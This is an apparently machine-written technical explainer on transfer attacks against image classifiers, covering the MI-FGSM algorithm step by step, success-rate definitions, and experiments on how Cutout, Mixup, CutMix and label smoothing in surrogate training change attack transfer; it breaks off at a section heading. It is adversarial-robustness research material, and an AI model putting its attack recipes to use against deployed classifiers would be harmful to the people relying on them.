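# Data augmentation in surrogate training and the transfer of adversarial examples

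## Transfer attacks and training augmentation

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see nothing wrong with it, yet an image classifier gives it the wrong label. These alterations often transfer, meaning that changes computed against one classifier also fool others, including some whose inner workings the attacker has never seen. Training an image classifier routinely includes data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips, rotates or recolours each photograph before the network processes it, without changing its label.

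An attacker who cannot access a classifier's internals computes the adversarial perturbation on a surrogate model, which was trained on augmented images. The augmentation was designed to improve accuracy, and its effect on transfer cannot be inferred from the accuracy figures.

### Attacking one model through another

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for a classifier. The attacker looks for a nearby image $x^*$ that $f$ gets wrong, within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value:

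$$\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 in either direction. An untargeted attack succeeds when $f(x^*)$ is anything other than $y$, while a targeted attack succeeds only when $f(x^*)$ is the label the attacker chose beforehand. For example, if the target label for a photograph of a beagle is "toaster", a targeted attack fails when the classifier outputs "basset hound".

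An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can compute its gradients, and black-box otherwise. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, sorts black-box attacks by what the attacker gets back from the classifier: output scores, only labels, or nothing. The last kind is the transfer attack. The attacker crafts $x^*$ on a *surrogate*, a model whose gradients they can compute, then submits the finished image to the *target*, the model they want to fool.

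*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) attributes transfer to the similar decision boundaries that different models learn around the same image. These boundaries still differ in places, and an attack that exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate's boundary will fool only the surrogate.

### The sign-gradient attack with momentum

The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step. It computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss $J$ with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The iterative version takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

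Taking more attack steps raises the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on other models. Dong and colleagues crafted images on Inception v3, a classifier for the 1,000-category ImageNet photo collection, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A one-step attack fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and the related network Inception v4 on 28.2%. A ten-step attack fooled Inception v3 on 100% but Inception v4 on only 22.8%. They attribute the drop to overfitting, in which the iterative attack settles into a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss that other models may not share.

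Their remedy, MI-FGSM (momentum iterative fast gradient sign method), keeps a running sum $g$ of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

In order, the attack does this:

1. Start from the clean image, $x^*_0 = x$, with $g_0 = 0$. Choose the number of steps $T$ and set the step size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$.
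2. Run the current image through the surrogate and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Divide that gradient by the sum of its absolute values. Raw gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, and without the division one large gradient could swamp the sum.
4. Multiply the old sum by the decay factor $\mu$ and add the new gradient.
5. Move each pixel value by $\alpha$, up where the sum is positive and down where it is negative.
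6. Return to step 2 until $T$ steps are done.

With $\epsilon = 16/255$ and $T = 10$, each step changes a pixel value by 1.6/255, so ten steps cannot exceed the budget. Implementations with other step sizes clip the image back into the budget after every step.

With momentum, each step depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one. If a pixel's normalised gradient over three steps is +3, −1 and −1, in arbitrary units, plain iteration moves the pixel up once and down twice, so it ends one step below where it began. With $\mu = 1$, the running sum is 3, then 2, then 1, so the pixel moves up three times. In the experiment above, MI-FGSM with $\mu = 1$ still fooled Inception v3 on 100% of images and raised the share that fooled Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%.

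For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label. This takes longer, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks compared with 10 for untargeted ones.

MI-FGSM is the default base attack in the benchmark, but its success varies with the target model. From a ResNet-50 surrogate, a widely used convolutional network, it fools the older convolutional network VGG-16 on 57.9% of images but the vision transformer ViT on only 14.5%. GRA, a later gradient-based method, reaches 46.3% on ViT from the same surrogate, so the gain comes entirely from the attack. Measuring how much an attacker could gain by changing the surrogate instead requires a carefully chosen standard of comparison.

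### What a success rate counts

The transfer success rate is the share of perturbed images that the target misclassifies. Papers differ in which images they count in the denominator, and some also add conditions to the numerator.

In a hypothetical test, the target classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack. After the attack it gets 500 wrong, including the 200 it already had wrong and 300 new ones. On 270 of those 300, the surrogate was also right before the attack and wrong after it.

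| Counting rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All perturbed images | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Only images the target had right | 300 / 800 | 37.5% |
| Both models right before and wrong after, out of all images | 270 / 1,000 | 27% |

The formula of Wang and colleagues follows the first rule, which in this example would give 20% for unperturbed images. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing 1,000 images that all their models classify correctly, so the first two rules agree. The third row uses the condition in the definition of transferability from *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a study of what makes a good surrogate.

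The choice of which images to count can reverse a comparison between targets. If a second target classifies 950 of the same images correctly and the attack fools it on 430 of those, its error rate over all images is 48%, slightly better than the first target's 50%. But the attack fools it on 45.3% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 37.5% for the first target, so by that measure it is clearly the weaker of the two.

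Comparing surrogates against one fixed target is less likely to mislead. The first two rules then rank the surrogates the same way, as long as the images that the target misclassified before the attack stay misclassified after it. The third rule also depends on the surrogate's own accuracy, because an image doesn't count as a success if the surrogate misclassified it from the start or if the attack failed on the surrogate itself. Augmentation changes that accuracy, so part of a difference measured under this rule may be unrelated to how well the perturbations transfer.

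### Gradient similarity and smoothness

Two properties of the loss are often used to explain why one surrogate has a higher success rate than another, and Zhang and colleagues give a measurable definition of each. Let $F$ be the surrogate, $G$ the target, and $\ell_F$ and $\ell_G$ their losses.

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients on the same image:

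$$S(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y) \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\|_2 \; \|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

The cosine similarity $S$ is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It affects transfer because, to first order, a short step of length $r$ along the surrogate's gradient changes the target's loss by $r\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|_2\, S$. When $S$ is near zero, a step that raises the surrogate's loss barely changes the target's.

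The cosine between the surrogate and target gradients is only a proxy for what MI-FGSM does, because the attack discards the gradient's magnitudes and keeps the signs. For a two-pixel image with surrogate gradient (3, 4) and target gradient (4, −3), the cosine is 0. The sign step raises both pixels equally, so the target's loss still goes up, since 4 − 3 = 1.

Smoothness concerns the surrogate alone. It measures how much the gradient changes as the image changes, through the Hessian $\nabla_x^2 \ell_F$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels:

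$$\sigma_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sigma_{\max}\!\left(\nabla_x^2 \ell_F(x,y)\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and the average runs over the data. A smaller $\sigma_F$ means a smoother model. The gradient at a point a small distance $r$ away can differ from the gradient here by roughly $\sigma_{\max} r$. An iterative attack collects gradients at ten or more points, and on a sharply curved surrogate those gradients may disagree with one another, so the attack follows bends in the loss that the target may not have.

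Zhang and colleagues support both ideas with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises with gradient similarity and with the smoothness of the surrogate, but a higher bound does not imply a higher actual transfer rate. The theorem also uses the worst similarity and the sharpest curvature anywhere in the data, whereas experiments report averages. It therefore gives a reason to measure both quantities, but does not establish how well they predict transfer.

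An attacker can also measure the surrogate's smoothness more easily than its gradient similarity to the target, because smoothness can be measured from the surrogate alone. Measuring similarity requires the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have, so they have to estimate similarity on stand-in models and hope that the real target resembles them.

### Four ways to augment a training image

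The augmentation policies below make random changes, without using the model's gradients. They differ from adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data.

**Random resized crop** cuts a patch from a training image and resizes it to the network's input size. The usual recipe goes back to *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the paper on Google's Inception network. It draws the patch's area uniformly from 8% to 100% of the image's area, with an aspect ratio between 3/4 and 4/3. Older pipelines cut patches of a fixed size, which changes an object's position in the frame but not its scale. Random resized crop changes both, and a patch at the 8% limit is magnified about 3.5 times relative to the full image.

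The code differs slightly from that description. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) describes TensorFlow's algorithm. It draws an aspect ratio $r$ (width over height), then draws a height $h$ evenly from those that keep the area within bounds. It sets the width to $rh$, checks that the patch fits, and picks a position at random. After too many failed attempts it returns the whole image. Since the area is $A = rh^2$, drawing heights evenly gives areas a density proportional to $1/\sqrt{A}$, which favours small crops. For square crops from a square image, with the 8% minimum area, about 30% would cover less than a quarter of the image, compared with about 18% if areas were drawn evenly. Two surrogates documented as using the same crop may therefore have trained on noticeably different images.

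**Colour jitter.** *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (2013) gives an early version. The trainer changes contrast, brightness and colour in a random order, each by a random factor $c$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Each change blends the image $x$ with a degraded copy $x_0$:

$$x' = c\,x + (1-c)\,x_0.$$

The degraded copy $x_0$ is black for brightness, uniform grey for contrast, and the black-and-white version of the photograph for colour. A factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged. A factor of 1.5 extrapolates away from $x_0$, so a brightness value of 100 becomes 150.

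People chose the ranges above by hand, whereas *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) chooses them by automated search. Each policy it considers contains five sub-policies. A sub-policy is two image operations in a fixed order, each with a probability of being applied and a magnitude. With 16 operations, 11 probabilities and 10 magnitudes to choose from, there are $(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$ possible policies.

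A small recurrent network, the controller, proposes a policy. The search program trains a classifier with that policy, measures its accuracy on held-out images, and uses the accuracy as a reward to update the controller. After about 15,000 proposals, it merges the five best policies into one with 25 sub-policies. For ImageNet, the search ran on a subset of 6,000 images from 120 classes, and the authors estimate that it took 15,000 GPU hours.

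The trainer picks one of the 25 sub-policies at random each time an image appears in training. One sub-policy in the ImageNet policy applies Posterize (fewer bits per pixel) with probability 0.4 and magnitude 8, then Rotate with probability 0.6 and magnitude 9. When the trainer picks this sub-policy, the image undergoes both operations 24% of the time, only the rotation 36%, only the posterizing 16%, and neither 24%.

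**RandAugment.** Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, dropped the separate search and nearly all of the parameters. Two numbers remain: $N$, how many operations to apply, and $M$, a single magnitude that all operations share. For each image the trainer draws $N$ operations, each with equal probability, from a list of 14:

- rotation, horizontal and vertical shear, and horizontal and vertical translation;
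- brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness, automatic contrast, histogram equalization, solarizing (inverting the bright pixels) and posterizing;
- identity, which does nothing.

A grid search over a few values of $N$ and $M$ replaces the controller. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the search selected $N = 2$ and $M = 9$.

### One photograph through RandAugment

Take a photograph of a beagle, 500 pixels wide and 375 high, with those ResNet-50 settings. On ImageNet, cropping and flipping come first.

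1. The crop draws 40% of the area at an aspect ratio of 4/3, a patch of about 316 by 237 pixels. Resizing it to 224 by 224 makes the dog a little narrower.
2. The flip has a probability of one half. This time it does not happen.
3. The first draw from the 14 operations gives rotation. The maximum is 30 degrees at magnitude 10, so $M = 9$ means 27 degrees, and chance sets the direction.
4. The second draw, from the same 14, gives colour. Its factor runs from 0.1 to 1.9, and $M = 9$ on a linear scale gives 1.72, a garishly saturated picture.
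5. The network receives a tilted, over-coloured beagle with the label "beagle".

The next time the photograph is used, the crop is different and the two operations drawn might be identity and posterize. Of the $14^2 = 196$ ordered pairs of operations, 115 (59%) include at least one rotation, shear or translation. With the other 41%, the only geometric changes to the image are the crop and the flip.

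A larger $M$ does not mean a stronger distortion for every operation. On the same linear scale, $M = 5$ gives a colour factor of exactly 1.0, which changes nothing. The name RandAugment does not specify a strength either. For the larger network EfficientNet-B5, Cubuk and colleagues found the best magnitude at 17, well above the nominal maximum of 10. An attacker therefore learns rather little from knowing that a model was trained with RandAugment unless they also know $N$, $M$ and preferably the code.

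### The two questions

AutoAugment and RandAugment each raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%. Both methods tuned their policies using accuracy alone, without selecting for a smooth loss or for gradients that resemble another model's. The first question is how these policies affect transfer when a model trained with them serves as the surrogate.

The second question is whether an attacker whose surrogate was trained with heavy augmentation can skip the transformations used during the attack. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduces diverse inputs (DI), which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing a gradient. The translation-invariant attack (TI) blurs the gradient to approximate an average over shifted images. Neither method changes the surrogate's weights, whereas training augmentation changes them once, before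 the attack starts.

Training a surrogate with an augmentation does not necessarily make the same transformation redundant at attack time. Cubuk and colleagues describe augmentation as a way to teach a model invariance, meaning that its output stays the same when its input is transformed. If a surrogate were perfectly invariant to a transformation, transforming the image first would leave the loss unchanged for every input, and therefore the gradient too, so the attack-time transformation would add nothing. But training gives only approximate invariance, mostly near natural images, and two functions with almost equal values can have very different gradients, so the transformation can still change the gradient that the attack uses.

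## A controlled experiment: surrogates trained with increasing augmentation

An experimenter can isolate the effect of augmentation on transfer by training several copies of one surrogate on the same photographs and varying only the augmentation. Zhang and colleagues did this with four augmentation methods, each at five strengths. One of them, Cutout, masks part of a training image and keeps the label. The other three change labels, and most of their results are far worse. The experiment did not include RandAugment, AutoAugment, cropping or colour jitter; of the four methods tested, Cutout is the closest to these.

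### Surrogates, targets and attack

The experiment used two photo datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32 by 32 pixel images. ImageNette contains images from ten ImageNet classes, resized here to 224 by 224 pixels.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). For ImageNette, they started with ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for 50 epochs. They trained three surrogates per setting, each with a different random seed, and averaged the results.

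The targets had different architectures from the surrogates. The CIFAR-10 targets were ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, and the ImageNette targets were VGG-16, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and Xception. Except where noted below, the targets were trained without any of the four augmentations.

The default attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative gradient attack, without momentum. An untargeted attack counted as a successful transfer only if both models classified the input correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

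The four augmentations work as follows:

- **Cutout** masks a random region smaller than $M \times M$ pixels. $M$ runs from 8 to 24 on CIFAR-10 and from 80 to 160 on ImageNette.
- **Mixup** blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, $\tilde{x} = b x_i + (1-b) x_j$ and $\tilde{y} = b y_i + (1-b) y_j$, with $b$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If $b = 0.7$, a beagle and a toaster become one ghostly double exposure with the label "70% beagle, 30% toaster". The strength is the probability of mixing, from 0.1 to 0.9.
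- **CutMix** pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels as Mixup does, with the same range of probabilities.
- **Label smoothing** leaves the image alone. It gives the correct class a probability of $1-p$ and spreads $p$ evenly over the other classes, with $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5.

Below, "mild" and "strong" mean the weakest and strongest of the five settings. On CIFAR-10, mild Cutout hides at most 6% of the image and strong Cutout at most 56%. On ImageNette the limits are 13% and 51%.

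### Whether the baseline used flips and crops

Zhang and colleagues compare every augmented surrogate with a standard one trained "without augmentations". That phrase is ambiguous because many CIFAR-10 training scripts flip and crop images by default, and researchers often omit these operations when they list their augmentations.

The project's public instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *TransferAttackSurrogates*, give training commands with options for adversarial training and several kinds of regularization. None of the commands has an option for flips or crops, so it is unclear from the instructions whether the script applies them to every model or to none.

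The baseline's accuracy of 94.40% on the CIFAR-10 test set is a better clue to whether it was trained with flips and small crops. A ResNet-18 usually reaches about that accuracy with both and falls several points short without them, so the baseline probably used both. If it did, the experiment measures the effect of adding Cutout to a lightly augmented surrogate, but not the effect of the flips and crops themselves.

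### Cutout on CIFAR-10

These are the success rates against the ResNet-50 target, in percent:

| Surrogate | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.3 | 79.9 | 92.8 | 39.4 |
| Mild Cutout | 51.5 | 78.7 | 93.0 | 35.8 |
| Strong Cutout | 37.7 | 63.9 | 84.7 | 17.4 |

Mild Cutout makes almost no difference to untargeted attacks. At 8/255 the gap to the baseline is 1.2 points, well within the error bars of 2 to 3 points, and at 16/255 the mild-Cutout surrogate does slightly better than the baseline against all four targets. In slides on the work, Zhang and colleagues say augmented surrogates have uniformly lower success rates than the baseline, which is too strong for this case.

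At a perturbation budget of 8/255, training the surrogate with strong Cutout lowers the attack success rate by 16 points against ResNet-50 and by 12 to 19 points against the other three targets. The drop is smaller at 16/255, where most attacks succeed whatever the surrogate.

Cutout reduces the success of targeted attacks more than that of untargeted ones. At 8/255, strong Cutout removes a fifth of the untargeted successes but more than half of the targeted ones. Even mild Cutout lowers the targeted success rate by 1.4 to 5.4 points in all twelve combinations of target and budget. These results all come from the same three surrogates, so they are weaker evidence than twelve separate experiments would be.

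The counting rule is unlikely to explain the drop. The strong-Cutout surrogate is slightly more accurate than the baseline (95.79% on test images), so if anything it has more images on which a transfer could count. Across the study's surrogates, the attack's success rate on the surrogate itself also hardly correlated with transfer (0.11 for this target and budget).

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that includes one needing no gradients, and this time also reported the middle setting. Against ResNet-50 at 8/255, untargeted attacks succeeded 62.9% of the time with the baseline surrogate. The rate was 62.4%, 55.5% and 49.5% with surrogates trained on masks up to 8, 16 and 24 pixels across, respectively. The decline begins between a maximum mask size of 6% of the image and one of 25%.

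### Cutout on ImageNette

Transfer success drops less for the fine-tuned ImageNette surrogates. At 8/255, strong Cutout lowers untargeted success against DenseNet-121 from 42.7% to 34.5%, against VGG-16 from 28.7% to 25.1%, and against MobileNetV2 from 18.3% to 17.3%. The average drop over the four targets is about 4 percentage points, compared with 16 on CIFAR-10.

Part of that contrast comes from the baseline's low success rate. Strong Cutout removes 14% of the baseline's successes on ImageNette and 19% on CIFAR-10, a much smaller difference. The datasets differ more on targeted attacks, where strong Cutout removes about 20% of the baseline's successes on ImageNette and 55% on CIFAR-10, again averaged over targets at 8/255.

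Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training schedule. The CIFAR-10 surrogates were trained on masked images from the first epoch, whereas the ImageNette surrogates were fine-tuned from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains the ImageNette classes. By their explanation, masking some pixels during fine-tuning isn't enough to erase what a network learned in pretraining.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because the two arms also differ in architecture, image size, number of epochs and learning rate. Fine-tuning also doesn't protect a surrogate in general, since mild label smoothing during the same 50 epochs cut the success rate against DenseNet-121 from 42.7% to 14.7%. Training the ImageNette surrogates from scratch, with everything else unchanged, would have tested the explanation directly.

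### The distribution-shift hypothesis

The idea for the experiment came from adversarial training. Adversarial examples transfer better from surrogates trained on slightly perturbed images than from standard ones, but this advantage disappears when the training perturbations are strong. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two opposing effects.

Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother. Suppose the loss is at a local minimum at a training image $x$, so that its gradient there is zero. The worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ then raises the loss by approximately

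$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_{\max}\,\epsilon^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Training against the worst perturbation therefore pushes $\sigma_{\max}$ down, and pushes harder as $\epsilon$ grows. Their measurements agree, with most of the gain coming at small budgets.

At the same time, the surrogate's gradients drift away from those of standard targets, and they go on drifting after the gain in smoothness has levelled off. The theory gives no reason for this drift, so Zhang and colleagues propose one. Let $D$ be the original distribution of images and labels and $D'$ the distribution that augmentation produces. Train one surrogate on each, and train the target on $D$. If $D'$ is far enough from $D$, they expect the average gradient similarity, measured on $D$, to satisfy

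$$\tilde{S}_D(\ell_{F_{D'}}, \ell_{G_D}) < \tilde{S}_D(\ell_{F_D}, \ell_{G_D}).$$

When two models are trained on the same distribution, pixel changes that raise one model's loss should be more likely to raise the other's. The four augmentations test this because they shift the training distribution without using adversarial examples.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) provide some support from a different kind of experiment in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*. They argue that an untargeted example transfers when it leaves the distribution of its own class, because all models do badly outside it, and that a targeted example transfers when it enters the distribution of the target class. They fine-tuned surrogates so that the input gradient would approximate the direction in which an image becomes more typical of a class, and report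 gains in targeted success of up to 40% in some cases.

If they are right, a surrogate needs to represent the natural images well, especially for a targeted attack, which has to reach one particular class. That would fit the larger targeted losses under Cutout. But Zhu and colleagues optimized the gradient directly, so their gains don't show that ordinary augmentation harms the gradient.

One weakness of the hypothesis is that "far enough" is undefined, because Zhang and colleagues offer no measure of distance between $D$ and $D'$. Within one augmentation, a larger mask or a higher mixing probability presumably means a larger shift, but we can't tell whether a 24-pixel mask shifts the data more or less than mixing every tenth image. If an augmentation did not reduce gradient similarity, a defender of the hypothesis could always reply that the shift was too small.

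### What changing the labels costs

For comparison, these are untargeted success rates at 8/255, in percent, with the mild setting before the slash and the strong one after it:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target | ImageNette, DenseNet-121 target |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79.9 | 42.7 |
| Cutout | 78.7 / 63.9 | 40.5 / 34.5 |
| Mixup | 57.1 / 31.3 | 22.7 / 12.0 |
| CutMix | 46.4 / 19.5 | 18.1 / 9.3 |
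| Label smoothing | 47.5 / 50.7 | 14.7 / 10.2 |

Mild Mixup blends only about one training image in ten, yet it reduces transfer more than strong Cutout, which can hide over half of an image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing the labels may harm gradient similarity more than changing the images does.

Mixup and CutMix can't show this on their own, because both also produce very odd images. Label smoothing is a cleaner test because it changes only the labels, but its result depends on the attack. With AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, mild label smoothing gives 54.3% against ResNet-50, better than the 49.5% from strong Cutout, although the error bars overlap. On ImageNette the expected order holds, with mild label smoothing below strong Cutout (14.2% and 35.4% with AutoAttack against DenseNet-121).

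So there is strong evidence that augmentation that changes labels reduces transfer more than augmentation that keeps them for the fine-tuned surrogates, but the evidence is weaker for the small ones. Either way, the large drops in transfer from Mixup and CutMix are a poor guide to the effect of policies that keep the label.

### Do similarity and smoothness account for the losses?

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.141 between the baseline ResNet-18 surrogate and a standard VGG-16 target. The average was 0.103 for the surrogate trained with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with CutMix and 0.035 with Mixup.

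A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value. A similarity of 0.141 is therefore well above chance, while 0.035 is fairly close to it.

The order broadly fits the hypothesis. Cutout reduces gradient similarity the least, and on ImageNette, where it reduces transfer only slightly, its similarity is about the same as the baseline's. The finer ranking is less certain. Zhang and colleagues' slides rank label smoothing last, behind Mixup and CutMix, but in the figures for VGG-16 it is slightly ahead of both.

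Smoothness follows a less regular pattern. The instructions on Ecosyste.ms specify that the code finds the Hessian eigenvalue of largest magnitude and reports its absolute value, so sharp downward curvature counts as roughness too. By this measure:

- Label smoothing makes the surrogate steadily smoother on both datasets as its strength rises.
- Cutout, Mixup and CutMix mostly make it rougher on CIFAR-10, though not in strict order of strength.
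- On ImageNette those three show no clear trend, and the results vary a lot between seeds.

Label smoothing makes the surrogate smoother, but transfer still gets worse, so smoothness alone can't make a good surrogate. Strong Cutout on CIFAR-10 worsens both properties, which is consistent with the theory, but the data don't show how much each contributes to the 16-point drop.

For the ResNet-50 target at 8/255, transfer success has a correlation of 0.84 with gradient similarity and 0.66 with smoothness, and the two together account for 89% of its variance. Its correlation with accuracy on clean images is −0.05. As the budget grows, smoothness matters more and gradient similarity at the starting image matters less, which is expected because the attack moves further from where similarity was measured.

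However, even if the correlation is high across a set of surrogates that includes adversarially trained and regularized models, it may not be high among the augmented surrogates alone. The experiments with augmented targets contain a clear exception.

### Matching the target's augmentation

If transfer suffers because the surrogate and target have different training distributions, an attacker who knows the target's augmentation should benefit from using it to train the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10. In the table below, "matched" means that the surrogate and target had the same augmentation. Each cell gives the result for the baseline surrogate, then the matched one.

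| Target trained with | Gradient similarity | Untargeted success (%) | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.135 → 0.140 | 76.33 → 79.11 | 38.80 → 32.91 |
| CutMix | 0.056 → 0.064 | 79.49 → 54.57 | 42.42 → 14.20 |
| Mixup | 0.038 → 0.160 | 69.25 → 54.43 | 37.46 → 15.81 |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 → 0.022 | 72.34 → 46.66 | 34.62 → 11.90 |

For Cutout, matching raises the untargeted rate by 2.8 points but lowers the targeted rate by 5.9, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong label should probably not use it. The comparison has no error bars and omits the mask size and perturbation budget. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, error bars for a VGG-16 target at 8/255 were around 3 points, so the untargeted gain could easily be noise.

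Matching is a mistake for the augmentations that change labels. In the Mixup row, the exception mentioned above, gradient similarity more than quadruples but the success rate falls by 15 points. The label smoothing row is odd for a different reason, because the attack from the baseline surrogate succeeds 72% of the time even though its gradients on clean images are nearly unrelated to the target's.

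Both results suggest that similarity on clean images only partly predicts where an iterative attack ends up, because the attack computes every gradient after the first on an image it has already changed. The roughness of Mixup surrogates on CIFAR-10 might explain the results in their row, since agreement at the starting image helps little if the surrogate's gradient soon changes direction. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by measuring similarity along the path of the attack, but they did not.

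Matching can work when the training method itself produces a good surrogate. Against a VGG-16 target adversarially trained on perturbations of Euclidean length at most 0.05, untargeted attacks from the baseline surrogate succeed 22.49% of the time, and those from a matched surrogate succeed 69.56% of the time.

The attacker often doesn't know the target's augmentation. For that case, Zhang and colleagues extend their hypothesis to say that a surrogate trained on the original distribution should align better than an augmented one, on average over many possible targets. They scored each augmented surrogate against six kinds of target, adding a point where its gradient similarity was higher than the baseline's and subtracting one where it was lower. Cutout scored −2, and the other three scored −4 each.

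The score is crude because it treats a difference of 0.001 the same as one of 0.1. For Cutout, four of the six differences are no larger than 0.005. Its similarity is clearly lower only against the standard and adversarially trained targets. Against augmented targets, Cutout performs about as well as the baseline.

### Better generalization, worse transfer

Augmentation is meant to help a model generalize to images it has not seen. One could reasonably expect it to help adversarial examples transfer too, because a model that has learned general features rather than quirks of its training set should have more in common with other models.

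The results contradict that expectation. Zhang and colleagues measured the generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy). On CIFAR-10, the baseline's gap is 5.60 points. Strong Mixup and strong CutMix have the smallest gaps, 3.87 and 4.06 points, but are the two worst surrogates, with 31.3% and 19.5% untargeted success against ResNet-50 at 8/255.

The same two have the lowest gaps on ImageNette. Strong CutMix has a gap of −15.27 points, so the model is more accurate on the test images than on its training images. Almost all of this comes from low training accuracy, which is 82.46% compared with 97.75% for the baseline. On test images, the CutMix model is only a point better than the baseline. A very negative gap here is therefore mainly a sign of difficult training rather than much better generalization.

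A small gap is not what ruins transfer either. Three CIFAR-10 surrogates have gaps between 4.80 and 4.96 points, and their success rates against ResNet-50 at 8/255 differ enormously:

| Surrogate | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Untargeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 95.20 | 4.80 | 97.5 |
| Mild Cutout | 95.09 | 4.91 | 78.7 |
| Mild Mixup | 95.04 | 4.96 | 57.1 |

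Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model toward weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, without altering the training data. Accuracy and generalization gap would barely help an attacker choose among these three, although one of them transfers 40 points better than another.

Yilin Wang and Farzan Farnia had earlier argued that better generalization improves transfer. When they limited the size of the surrogate's weights with spectral normalization, both generalization and transfer improved. Zhang and colleagues respond that this method also makes the model smoother, which could by itself explain the better transfer. Their own results give this explanation some support, since Mixup and CutMix improve test accuracy without the same gain in smoothness and do not improve transfer.

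### Implications for RandAugment, AutoAugment, cropping and colour jitter

All four policies keep the label, so the Cutout results are the relevant ones. They suggest that a mild policy will reduce transfer success only slightly, that a strong one may reduce it considerably when the surrogate trains from scratch, and that targeted attacks will weaken first. This extrapolates from one kind of image change to several others, and there are reasons to treat it as tentative.

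Cutout deletes part of the picture and leaves the position and value of every other pixel unchanged. Rotation and cropping move the pixels, and cropping also magnifies what it keeps. Colour jitter changes the value of nearly every pixel but not its position. These changes could make a surrogate's gradients rougher, as Cutout mostly did on CIFAR-10, or smoother. The argument that links adversarial training to smoothness is not enough to predict which, because it relies on training against the worst small perturbation, and a random rotation is neither small nor chosen to raise the loss.

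The experiment also doesn't show how the strength of a 24-pixel Cutout mask translates into RandAugment's two parameters. The usual ImageNet setting of two operations at magnitude 9 might correspond to mild Cutout, strong Cutout or something stronger than either.

The effect of cropping is the hardest to judge because the baseline probably included some already. The usual CIFAR-10 crop shifts the image by a few pixels, whereas a random resized crop may keep only 8% of a photograph. The ImageNette surrogates started from ImageNet classifiers, which were very likely trained with random resized crops. The baseline and Cutout surrogates would then both have inherited the effect of those crops, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

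The distribution-shift hypothesis also makes a different prediction when the target was trained with a heavy augmentation policy, because the unaugmented surrogate is then the one with the mismatched distribution. The Cutout-trained targets are the closest test, and they gave a small untargeted gain and a larger targeted loss. An attacker can't safely assume that either copying a target's RandAugment settings or avoiding RandAugment helps.

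The only models in the study trained with RandAugment are public vision transformers that also used Mixup, so their weak transfer can't be attributed to either augmentation.

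## Public checkpoints trained with modern recipes

Most attackers don't train their own surrogate. They download a checkpoint, a file of weights that someone else has trained, and inherit the augmentation policy used to train it. The developers usually chose that policy for accuracy and introduced it together with longer training, softened labels and mixed images. This makes it hard to tell from a public checkpoint how augmentation alone affected transfer.

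### Five recipes

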